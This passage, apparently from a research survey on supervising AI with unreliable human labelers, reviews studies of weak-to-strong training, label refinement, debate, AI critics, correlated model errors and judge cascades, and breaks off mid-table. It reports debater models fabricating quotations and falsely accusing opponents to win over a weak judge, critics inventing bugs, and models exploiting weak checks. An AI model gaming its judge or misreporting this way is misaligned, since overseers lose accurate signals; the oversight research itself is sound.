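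The experiment may overstate how little people cared about their choices. The explanation page didn't show the two answers side by side, and some participants probably trusted the page more than their memory. About 40% showed some sign of awareness, and some justified their original choice without reporting the swap. The experiment is better evidence that asking labelers for reasons isn't enough to show that they made a real judgment, because explanations written after unnoticed swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as much time.

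Planting swaps would also be a poor way to screen individual labelers, since nearly everyone would fail. Asking for the same judgment in different ways is more informative, and Ghafouri and colleagues describe four checks that do this.

| What the developer changes | What inconsistent answers suggest |
|---|---|
| Asks the same question in a later session | The labeler has no settled view |
| Rewords the question without changing its meaning | The wording shaped the choice |
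| Changes the order of the options | The labeler is choosing with little effort |
| Asks several questions about the same quality | Labelers understand the quality differently |

Repeated questions also give a rough estimate of guessing. Suppose a labeler has a firm view on some pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. The coin will give the same answer twice half the time, so the share of guesses is

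2 × (1 − the share of repeated pairs with the same answer)

If the labeler gives the same answer on 90% of repeated pairs, about 20% of the labels are guesses. The ten people who chose between chatbot answers matched their earlier choices only 68% of the time, which by the formula would mean they guessed on 64% of the pairs. But they could equally have had a weak preference on every pair, and two rounds of answers can't show which explanation is right. Either way, the developer should give those labels less weight.

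The developer has to plan these checks before collecting labels, because a dataset with one label per pair and no record of who gave it contains nothing to compare. The checks also don't test knowledge. A labeler who firmly believes that an outdated dose is correct will choose it in every session, however the question is worded and the answers are ordered, and only an item with a known answer will reveal the mistake.

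## Training on labels that are often wrong

Screening and weighting don't remove every wrong label, so developers need to know how the remaining ones affect a model. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested the two usual stages of training, imitating demonstrations and learning from preference labels, using data from unreliable supervisors. Imitation still worked fairly well, but preference training added almost no improvement. Preference labels helped more when the researchers used them to replace bad demonstrations.

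### Small models and hurried people as supervisors

The experiment needed tasks with known right answers and supervisors who often got them wrong. In most of the tests, the supervisor was a small language model. The researchers trained one copy of it on correct answers to half of the questions in a dataset, then had that copy write demonstrations for the other half. They trained a second copy to choose the better of two answers. Each training pair contained a correct answer and a worse one from a half-trained version of the first copy. A larger model, the student, then learned from the first copy's demonstrations and the second copy's choices.

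| Task | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math problems | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |
| Grade-school math problems | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
| Writing database queries | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 70B |
| Following instructions and refusing unsafe ones | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |

(The numbers after the names are the models' sizes in billions of parameters.)

In another test, online workers supervised Llama 3 70B. They wrote answers to 1,000 general instructions, in one to two minutes each, and compared pairs of answers, in about 30 seconds per pair. They were not allowed to use Google or ChatGPT.

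In all four settings with small models, the student that imitated its supervisor's demonstrations became more accurate than the supervisor. It still did much worse than the same model trained on correct demonstrations, because it had learned some of the supervisor's mistakes.

The researchers tried to correct such mistakes with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable and the rejected one less probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. DPO brought little or no improvement, and sometimes made the student worse, when the unreliable supervisor chose the preferred answers. It did improve the student when the researchers used correct answers to make the choices, even though the student had first been trained on faulty demonstrations.

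### Correcting the demonstrations instead of the model

Ye and colleagues propose a different use for the comparisons, which they call iterative label refinement. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the questions from the half it did not train on, so that it can't just repeat demonstrations it has learned.
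3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Where the supervisor prefers the new answer, put it in place of the demonstration. Replace no more than 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the most confident choices.
5. Train a fresh copy of the original model on the revised dataset.

A supervisor's choices can be fairly inaccurate and still improve the data. Suppose the new answer is right and the demonstration is wrong in 150 cases, and the reverse is true in another 150. A supervisor who chooses correctly 60% of the time accepts 90 good replacements and 60 bad ones, for a net gain of 30 correct demonstrations. A supervisor who guesses at random gains nothing on average, and one who is right 40% of the time loses 30.

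The comparisons were necessary, however. When the researchers replaced demonstrations with the models' answers without asking the supervisor, performance fell on every task.

The table shows the accuracy of Mistral 7B on math problems, with Gemma 2B as its supervisor. The last row shows the best result after four rounds from three versions of DPO that other researchers designed to cope with noisy preference labels.

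| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO adjusted for noisy labels | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |

Label refinement also beat DPO in the other three settings and in the test with hurried people. The researchers gave DPO a reasonably fair trial, using only the 15% of comparisons about which the supervisor was most confident, because using all of them reduced DPO's accuracy after one round from 36% to 32%. But label refinement's advantage is only a few points, and the researchers consider the method unnecessary when supervision is reliable.

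Their explanation centers on DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty is weak, training pushes the student towards whatever the supervisor mistakenly prefers, much as other models have learned to pass weak checks. A strong penalty, however, keeps the student from unlearning the mistakes it picked up from the demonstrations. When the comparisons are reliable, a weak penalty works well.

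Label refinement avoids the dilemma because each round trains a fresh model, which can differ greatly from the last. A bad comparison can still put a wrong answer into the dataset, but the model only imitates that answer. Training doesn't push it to keep exaggerating whatever the supervisor likes.

Ye and colleagues also suggest that the adjusted versions of DPO helped so little because some of them assume labels are wrong at random, whereas the supervisors in the study made systematic mistakes.

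### How much a strong model recovers from a weak teacher

OpenAI researchers had already shown that a student can outperform its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they trained strong models in the GPT-4 family on labels from much weaker ones. They compared each student with its weak teacher and with a "ceiling", the same strong model trained on correct labels:

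share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, but sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were closer |
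| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

The last task, which reward models perform in RLHF, had the worst results. Those results improved by 10 to 20 points when the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT answers, without the preference labels.

Encouraging the student to favor its own confident predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels, improved results on the language questions. For the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method relies on the student being more accurate than its teacher. If both made the same mistake, the method would presumably make the student more confident in it.

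Longer training can also do harm. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, because the student had begun to learn the teacher's mistakes. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 points of the gap, but the researchers needed the correct labels to find that moment. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly finds, through mathematical analysis, that the teacher's accuracy and calibration limit what the student can achieve, and that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's errors.

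Newer methods recover far more of the gap in small tests. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents at Anthropic that searched for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model on preference labels from a half-billion-parameter model. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, recovered 97% within five days for about $18,000.

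These agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see their scores against the correct labels, which guided their search. A developer with unreliable labelers would not have that help. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

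### Why random errors wash out and misconceptions don't

A student can outperform its teacher because training averages over similar examples. Suppose that 30% of the labels are wrong at random and that 25 training examples depend on the same fact about a drug. A model that learns one answer for all 25 will learn the right one about 98% of the time, just as a majority of 25 independent labelers would. The errors mainly lower the model's confidence in that answer, to about 70%. Averaging can't correct a wrong label if the fact appears in only one example.

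Suppose the labelers have misconceptions about three drugs out of ten, so every label on those three is wrong and the rest are right. The labels are still 70% accurate overall, but the model learns three false facts with full confidence.

Burns and colleagues tested this directly on science questions. They trained simple classifiers on the internal features of a GPT-4-family model, using label sets that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of mistakes.

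| Source of the wrong labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| Random flips | Much more accurate than the labels |
| A weaker classifier whose mistakes the student could reproduce exactly | Little better than the classifier |
| The same kind of classifier, plus random flips | About as accurate as the classifier before the flips |

In the last case, training removed the random errors and kept the consistent ones. Consistent errors can also follow a trivial pattern. When the researchers put all the wrong labels on the longest questions, students learned these mistakes much faster than they learned a weak model's mistakes.

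In an extreme version of the test, the researchers added a sentence to each question giving the teacher's label, right or wrong, and asked what the student thought. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. When the training also encouraged the student to trust its own predictions, the share fell from around 80% to about 5%.

People can also make consistent errors. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) recruited five people for a task that involved predicting gender. Their labels had "perfect consistency" but were correct for only 53.8% of the training examples and 60% of the test examples.

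### Labeling only what people find easy

If labels on hard items are unreliable, a developer could have people label only easy items, the opposite of targeted feedback, and rely on the model to apply what it learns to hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, mainly with Llama 2 70B. They sorted science, mathematics and trivia questions by human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps. They then gave the model either easy or hard questions with correct answers to learn from, sometimes as few as eight or ten examples in its prompt, and tested it on hard questions.

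Their measure resembles the one for weak teachers, but the starting point is the model without any examples or extra training:

share of the gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

Here "easy" and "hard" are the model's scores on hard questions after learning from easy or hard examples. If the untrained model scores 50%, and hard examples raise its score to 60% while easy ones raise it to 58%, then the easy examples recover 80% of the gap. In the experiments, easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100%. The researchers think the model already had most of the knowledge and the examples only prompted the model to use it, which would explain why so few were enough.

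They also deliberately mislabeled some of the training questions, making errors on hard questions at twice the rate of easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on easy questions gave better results, even on the hard test. An error rate of 20% is realistic. The researchers cite evidence that people who have a PhD or are studying for one get up to 40% of some specialized physics questions wrong. If the errors in the hard labels came from shared misconceptions instead of being scattered, easy questions might be the better choice at an even lower error rate.

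The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. In one test on college science questions, training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade examples recovered 57%. Burns and colleagues found a clearer failure in chess, where training on easy puzzles improved the average score across all puzzles but left the models no better, and sometimes slightly worse, on the hardest ones. Prompting a model to use knowledge it already has may not help if it lacks the skill.

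Later studies are less encouraging. Kordi and colleagues divided each of six public exams into ten levels of difficulty and trained seven models on one level at a time. Training helped most on neighboring levels and less on more distant ones, and it sometimes made the models worse. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that when models were trained by reinforcement learning on easier problems, their gains did not carry over to harder ones, while models trained on hard problems could also solve easy ones.

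The researchers disagree partly because they define difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues used difficulty for models, while Hase and colleagues mostly used difficulty for people. The two overlap only loosely, so questions that people find easy probably include many that models find hard. If a developer chose questions that labelers can answer reliably, the model would therefore get a broader mix than Kordi's easiest level. But for the same reason, those questions may include few examples of what the model needs to learn.

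The training method may also matter. Kordi and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues in which language models trained on easy tasks did not necessarily improve on hard ones, but reward models could. If this holds more widely, labels on easy tasks may be more useful for training reward models than as demonstrations for language models to imitate.

### When the model learns the wrong lesson from easy items

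Easy examples can also fail to show the model which quality the developer cares about. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that reads a model's internal activity on simple true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested it on harder material. They also tested methods that use no human labels.

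When the researchers added a character who agreed at random with one of two solutions to a math problem, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation or a change of tense did much less harm. On politicians' statements, nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning more closely than its truth, even when the question was about truth. The methods were also about as confident on political value judgments, which have no right answer, as on math problems.

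The probe did better at spotting malicious computer commands. With Llama 3.1 70B, it rated a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That was better than the other methods when they had few or no malicious examples to learn from. With the smaller 8B model, the figure was only 67%.

Some of these tests were artificial, and Canavan and colleagues did not retrain whole models as the earlier experiments had. Still, the tests point to a practical danger for developers who label only easy items. Without correct labels for the hard items, the method can fail without anyone noticing. Paying experts to label a small sample of hard items would at least show whether the model had learned the intended task.

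### How simulated mistakes differ from people's

Most of these experiments used small models in place of ignorant people. This makes the research less expensive and keeps the right answers available, but it may make the results look too good. Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of their teacher model's mistakes, perhaps because models have difficulty reproducing each other's errors. Common human misconceptions probably appear many times in a large model's training text, so it may imitate them much more easily than a small model's errors.

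The tasks may also have made success easier. The strong models had probably seen similar questions, along with correct answers from people, during their original training, so they needed only a little prompting to answer correctly. Burns and colleagues warn that knowledge no person has written down may be harder to draw out. But they got a similar result with image models that had learned without any labels, where the students recovered 42% and 58% of the gap.

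Small models also make mistakes for different reasons than non-expert people do. The supervisors in the label refinement study had trained on correct answers and failed because of their limited ability. A non-expert judging a drug dose may have learned no rule, or may have learned a false one and may apply it in the same way to every question.

The test with online workers is closer to real labeling, but it mainly limited the workers' time. Someone with two minutes to answer a general question will probably leave things out or make slips, and other people won't make the same mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest a harder test, in which third-graders would supervise the strongest models. The children's mistakes would come from what they haven't learned, and many children would make the same ones.

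## Helping non-experts judge with AI critics and debate

A developer can also give an unsure labeler a model to help. The model may know the medicine or the programming library that the labeler doesn't, but it also makes mistakes, and these are hard for the labeler to notice. Researchers have tested chatbots that answer a labeler's questions, critics that point out faults in an answer, and debates in which two models defend opposite answers.

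### The sandwiching test

To measure whether help works, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the labelers don't. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which a model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts use the model to do a task as reliably as they can, without help from the experts, who then score the result. If the non-experts come close to expert quality, the same method might work on tasks where nobody can score the result.

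Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first experiment of this kind at Anthropic, using known answers in place of experts. Participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from the exam MMLU and others from QuALITY, where participants had five minutes for a story of about 5,000 words.

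| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model, weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The pairs did better than either partner alone because people learned how to question the model. They came to trust its facts but not its arithmetic. For exam questions, some asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether the model contradicted itself. For stories, they asked for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

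Unlike real labelers, these participants saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn when the model was reliable. Each figure for people also comes from only four participants, after the researchers excluded one person per task who had done much better alone than the rest, and better than the model. Even with help, people were overconfident. When the weighted vote gave an answer 99% confidence, that answer was right on 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the reading questions.

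The result is now mostly of historical interest, because leading models score above 90% on MMLU and people like these would have little to add. But *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses the design, applying it to people who describe the software they want in ordinary language but can't check the code.

### Debate when the judge hasn't read the text

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to let labelers hear both sides of a question, rather than the one side they hear from a single chatbot. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so a judge can recognize a flaw they would never have found alone once an opponent points it out.

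*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on science fiction stories from QuALITY. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read the story, and each defended one of two answers for three rounds. The judge never saw the story. A program checked every quotation in the debate against the text and marked the ones that matched, and the judge knew to trust only those.

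The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model defends one answer and responds to questions. The model defended the wrong answer half the time, and the judge didn't know when.

| What the judge had | People as judges | Models as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

People who judged after reading a debate came close to the 89% that readers with the full text had scored in earlier research, although Khan and colleagues expect such readers would score higher on the clear-cut questions they selected. When judges chose wrongly, it was usually because the model defending the right answer had picked weak quotations. Letting judges ask questions during the debate made no difference.

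The researchers then made the arguments more persuasive by generating many drafts and keeping those that another model rated most convincing. In debates, this raised the judges' accuracy, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. With a single adviser, accuracy fell, because it helped wrong answers more. Ordinary RLHF resembles the single-adviser case, since it rewards one model for answers that a labeler approves, and no one argues against them.

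### Why debate helps less when the judge lacks skill

Khan's judges lacked only access to a text, but a non-expert labeler often lacks the skill to use one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They used nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters and only models as judges. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

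The table shows how each judge did with a debate compared with answering alone. The second column covers five of the six tasks because the sixth involved pictures, which only one judge could see.

| Judge | Judge couldn't see the article | Judge had the same information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
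| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the debaters' equal | Better | Worse |

A verified quotation gives the judge a missing fact, and any judge who can read can use it. When the debate was about opened ampules, a debater could quote the sentence about ampules from the standard, and almost any labeler could see that it settles the dispute. But two debaters might calculate a dose for a patient with failing kidneys using different formulas that they both quote correctly. The labeler then has to know which formula applies, which is the knowledge the labeler lacks. Debate can also mislead a judge that could have answered correctly alone, by exposing it to a skilled argument for the wrong answer.

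Khan and colleagues expected this difficulty and warn that, without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story. They suggest that debates in other fields will need their own kinds of checkable evidence, such as simulations or experimental data. Kenton and colleagues found that where an article existed, every judge did best by reading it directly, so developers should give labelers the source when they can.

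The single adviser in these experiments is also less reliable than a real model, since it is wrong half the time by design. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On tasks where the judge had the same information as the model, that answer was right 84% of the time. With a single adviser, judges found the model's right and wrong answers about equally convincing. With an opponent, they rejected many more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones.

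Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how accurate the model already is. If the model is right on 84 of 100 questions, a labeler who always agrees with it also gets 84 right. If an opponent helps the labeler catch half of the 16 mistakes, debate improves on that score only if the labeler wrongly rejects fewer than eight of the 84 right answers. A more accurate model leaves fewer mistakes to catch, so fewer wrong rejections are enough to cancel the gain.

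*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) identifies two conditions for debate to help on programming and logic problems. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check. In two model pairings where debate didn't help, the judge checked far less once a critic joined. Where debate did help, one independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable improvement.

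### Critics that find bugs and invent them

OpenAI had tried a single critique two years earlier. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on faults in programs that ChatGPT had written. To get known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the programs and describe each one. The contractors also tested each bug on a critic and were supposed to keep only those it missed at least once in three attempts.

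Other contractors from the pool that labeled ChatGPT's training data then reviewed the programs. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each review, and could run the code and consult manuals. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than they did. On programs with natural mistakes, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think people did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. They also think reviewers lacked some relevant knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and that some of the bugs were hard to find.

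CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones, so the researchers had to choose a length that balanced the two. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete or edit them, the teams caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added them, so they mostly filtered the model's claims, which programmers can do well because they can run the code.

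The tests provide less evidence about false alarms on good programs, because every program in the two main test sets had a known bug. Suppose 20 of 100 programs contain a bug, and a critic flags 16 of those along with 16 of the 80 good ones. Half of its warnings are then false, and a labeler who believes them all marks 16 good programs as faulty. Critics can still help audit existing labels. CriticGPT found hundreds of mistakes in ChatGPT training data that labelers had rated "flawless", and most of those tasks didn't involve code.

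Critics may make more things up when their training rewards winning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), two models debated mathematics problems before a deliberately weakened judge. The second debater routinely made up quotations or falsely claimed that the first had misread the question, rather than criticizing the mathematics, and easily swayed the judge. Letting the first debater reply seemed to help. Khan's quotation checker would have caught the made-up quotations automatically, which is a strong reason to include one.

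### Debates in front of people, 2025 and 2026

Two newer studies tested debate on people who already held beliefs about the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after hearing from one or two copies of GPT-4o, which could cite sources.

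In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the subject. The debaters and the adviser were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

| Study | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
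| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The averages for a single adviser combine large shifts toward and away from the right answer. In Rahman's study, when people started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, 75% changed their minds. When they started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, half gave it up. People with mainstream views benefited most from hearing two sides, reaching 71% accuracy with a debate and 56% with one adviser. For skeptics, the figures were 69% and 64%, a difference that could be due to chance.

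Participants in Carro's study started below 50% accuracy, so tossing a coin after the debate would have produced almost nine points of the 16-point gain. Their final accuracy, based on only about 90 judgments, wasn't clearly better than guessing. Combining several people's judgments, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy, but having people discuss the debate with one another didn't improve accuracy.

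In the same study, models were less reliable judges than people. A debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both models answered most questions correctly before the debate, so they had less to gain from it than people did.

People therefore judge better after a debate than after hearing one adviser who may be wrong, and this has held across several subjects. Their accuracy depends on the evidence they can check, ranging from 58% on unfamiliar science with no verified sources to 88% on a story with verified quotations. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that no leading AI company has been documented using such methods in production. Companies disclose little about how they label data, so some may use them privately.

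### When the labeler asks a chatbot

Labelers can already get help from any public chatbot. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge with a single adviser. Some developers openly allow labelers to use chatbots, as Skywork AI did. It is hard to measure how often labelers use them without permission, because those who do have a reason to hide it. The researchers who tested hurried readers and programmers had to remove some recruits for cheating with ChatGPT.

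The effect on labels is easier to study. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deceptive replies, unsafe plans and false statements. Three people answered each question, and the study used their most common answer. In one condition, they saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. The results below are converted to counts per 1,000 questions.

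| | People alone | People shown the model's candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Right where the model was right (653 questions) | 498 | 546 |
| Right where the model was wrong (347 questions) | 127 | 71 |
| Right in total | 625 | 617 |

Total accuracy barely changed, but people corrected 44% fewer of the model's mistakes. A developer who pays labelers to catch those mistakes wouldn't detect this loss by checking total accuracy. A second form of help, using Gemini, raised total accuracy by two points but caused a similar loss.

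Offering alternatives didn't prevent this. On two of the datasets, when the model's favorite answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% and 16% of the time. They didn't know which candidate the model favored, so they probably found the model's reasons for the wrong answer more convincing.

Shi and colleagues caution that they didn't set up the conditions as a controlled experiment, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change. The effect also varied by task. Help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but the candidate list lowered it by 26 points on one set of factual questions. Still, the overall pattern agrees with the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, in which people copied more of the AI's mistakes once they could see its verdict. Bowman and colleagues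 cite earlier research which found that people and AI make better joint decisions when the person attempts the problem before seeing the AI's answer. A developer could ask labelers to record one answer before consulting a chatbot and another afterward, and keep both.

### Different models, the same mistakes

A labeler who copies one chatbot's answer to check another's still adds something if the two models make different mistakes, but models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random picks from the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different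 companies.

Wrong reference labels probably account for some of this, since two models that both answer a mislabeled question correctly appear to share an error. As with Humanity's Last Exam, the effect grows as models improve. But MMLU has too few known faults to explain an average of 60%, because the models miss far more questions than are known to be faulty.

Kim and colleagues also had one model grade the other models' answers instead of using reference labels. It scored weaker models too high, because it accepted wrong answers that it shared with them, and stronger models too low, because it couldn't recognize right answers to questions it had missed. A labeler who relies on an older or cheaper chatbot to check a newer one would pass on both kinds of mistake.

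In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. A majority vote of all fifteen got 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

The vote lost accuracy partly because it weighted weak and strong models equally. The fifteen models averaged about 75%, and the weakest scored 58%. But fifteen voters who are each right 75% of the time and err independently would reach about 98%, so shared mistakes reduced accuracy far more than weak models did. Some questions also depended on a recent ruling or a document the models hadn't received, and voting couldn't supply that missing information.

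Manrique and colleagues add that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answer. But with four options, fifteen models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. A labeler still has to recognize the right answer, and a citation to a statute they can open helps with that more than another vote does.

In Shi and colleagues' data, people's errors correlated less with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's errors did with Gemini's (0.60). An unaided person therefore offered more new information than a second model of similar accuracy.

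The overlap may still be large where people and models have the same misconceptions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by models from three companies on 568 yes-or-no questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Part of that correlation arises because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. Spiro also found that models were too optimistic or pessimistic on subjects similar to those on which human forecasters had erred before ChatGPT existed. This evidence is weak because it covers only five subject areas, but it fits the idea that models learned people's errors from their writing. Spiro found no clear sign that models' errors had since spread to the human forecasters, who were experienced and more accurate than the models.

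A critic that makes the same mistake as the labeler will not flag it. Debate offers some protection because its rules assign one copy of the model to argue for a different answer, even if both copies would give the same answer on their own. This only works if the right answer is one of the two being debated.

### Breaking a task into smaller judgments

Another way to help non-experts is to divide a question they can't judge into parts they can. Someone who can't evaluate a whole research report might be able to check whether a quotation is accurate or a sum is right. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that this won't always remove the need for expert judgment. The paper considers reports on whether a new AI system is safe. One part of such a report might be how much an experiment on a small model reveals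 about a large one. Even experts disagree about that, and methods that split tasks generally assume that one person can judge each part correctly.

Bowkis and colleagues themselves reply that splitting is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say it is an open question whether this holds for safety research. The parts may also need to be much easier. Suppose a labeler judges the whole report correctly 60% of the time, and splitting it produces five parts that must all be judged correctly. If the labeler judges each part correctly 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all five judgments are right only 59% of the time, so splitting gains nothing. At 95% per part, all five are right 77% of the time.

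Recombining the parts causes a second problem. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is one in five. A labeler could judge each study correctly on its own and still be far too confident in the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues consider this problem unsolved because current methods have no good way to account for such dependence.

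Shi's study tested a second form of help, task splitting, in a small trial. Gemini divided each question into subtasks, answered the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. On a set of questions about world cultures, it filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people were again mostly reviewing the model's answers, in smaller pieces.

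## When to call an expert, and what it costs

Even with a good critic or a well-run debate, some answers need a specialist, and specialists are too expensive to check everything. The usual compromise is to have a cheap judge check every item and pass the ones it is unsure about to a better, more expensive judge. This escalation works only if the cheap judge tends to be unsure when it is wrong. Researchers have recently tested this with pairs of automated judges. Both cost little enough to run on every item, so the researchers can see what the cheap one would have missed.

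### An automated judge that passes on its doubtful cases

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) studies JEV, a low-cost judge from the company TypeSafe. JEV reads a question, two answers and some instructions, and returns a probability for each permitted verdict, with no explanation. The paper uses the larger probability as JEV's confidence. Because the order of the answers can influence a judge, JEV judges each pair twice, the second time with the answers swapped, and a program averages the results. If JEV gives answer A a 96% chance of being better when A comes first and 86% when it comes second, its confidence in A is 91%.

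If the threshold is 90%, the program accepts this verdict. When a verdict falls below the threshold, the program discards it and calls OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which judges the pair without seeing JEV's choice. Li and colleagues call this a cascade. JEV costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 Astra about $12, so nearly all of the cascade's cost comes from the pairs sent to GPT-6 Astra.

JEV does about as well as GPT-6 when the evidence for a verdict is in the text, for example when judging whether a supplied passage supports an answer. It falls behind when it has to work something out, by 7 points on expert knowledge, 13 on programming, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles.

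The table shows how the cascade performed on pairs that the researchers had not used to choose the threshold. RewardBench contains mostly ordinary comparisons, while JudgeBench and PPE test whether an answer to a difficult question is correct. Cost is relative to having GPT-6 judge every pair.

| Pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
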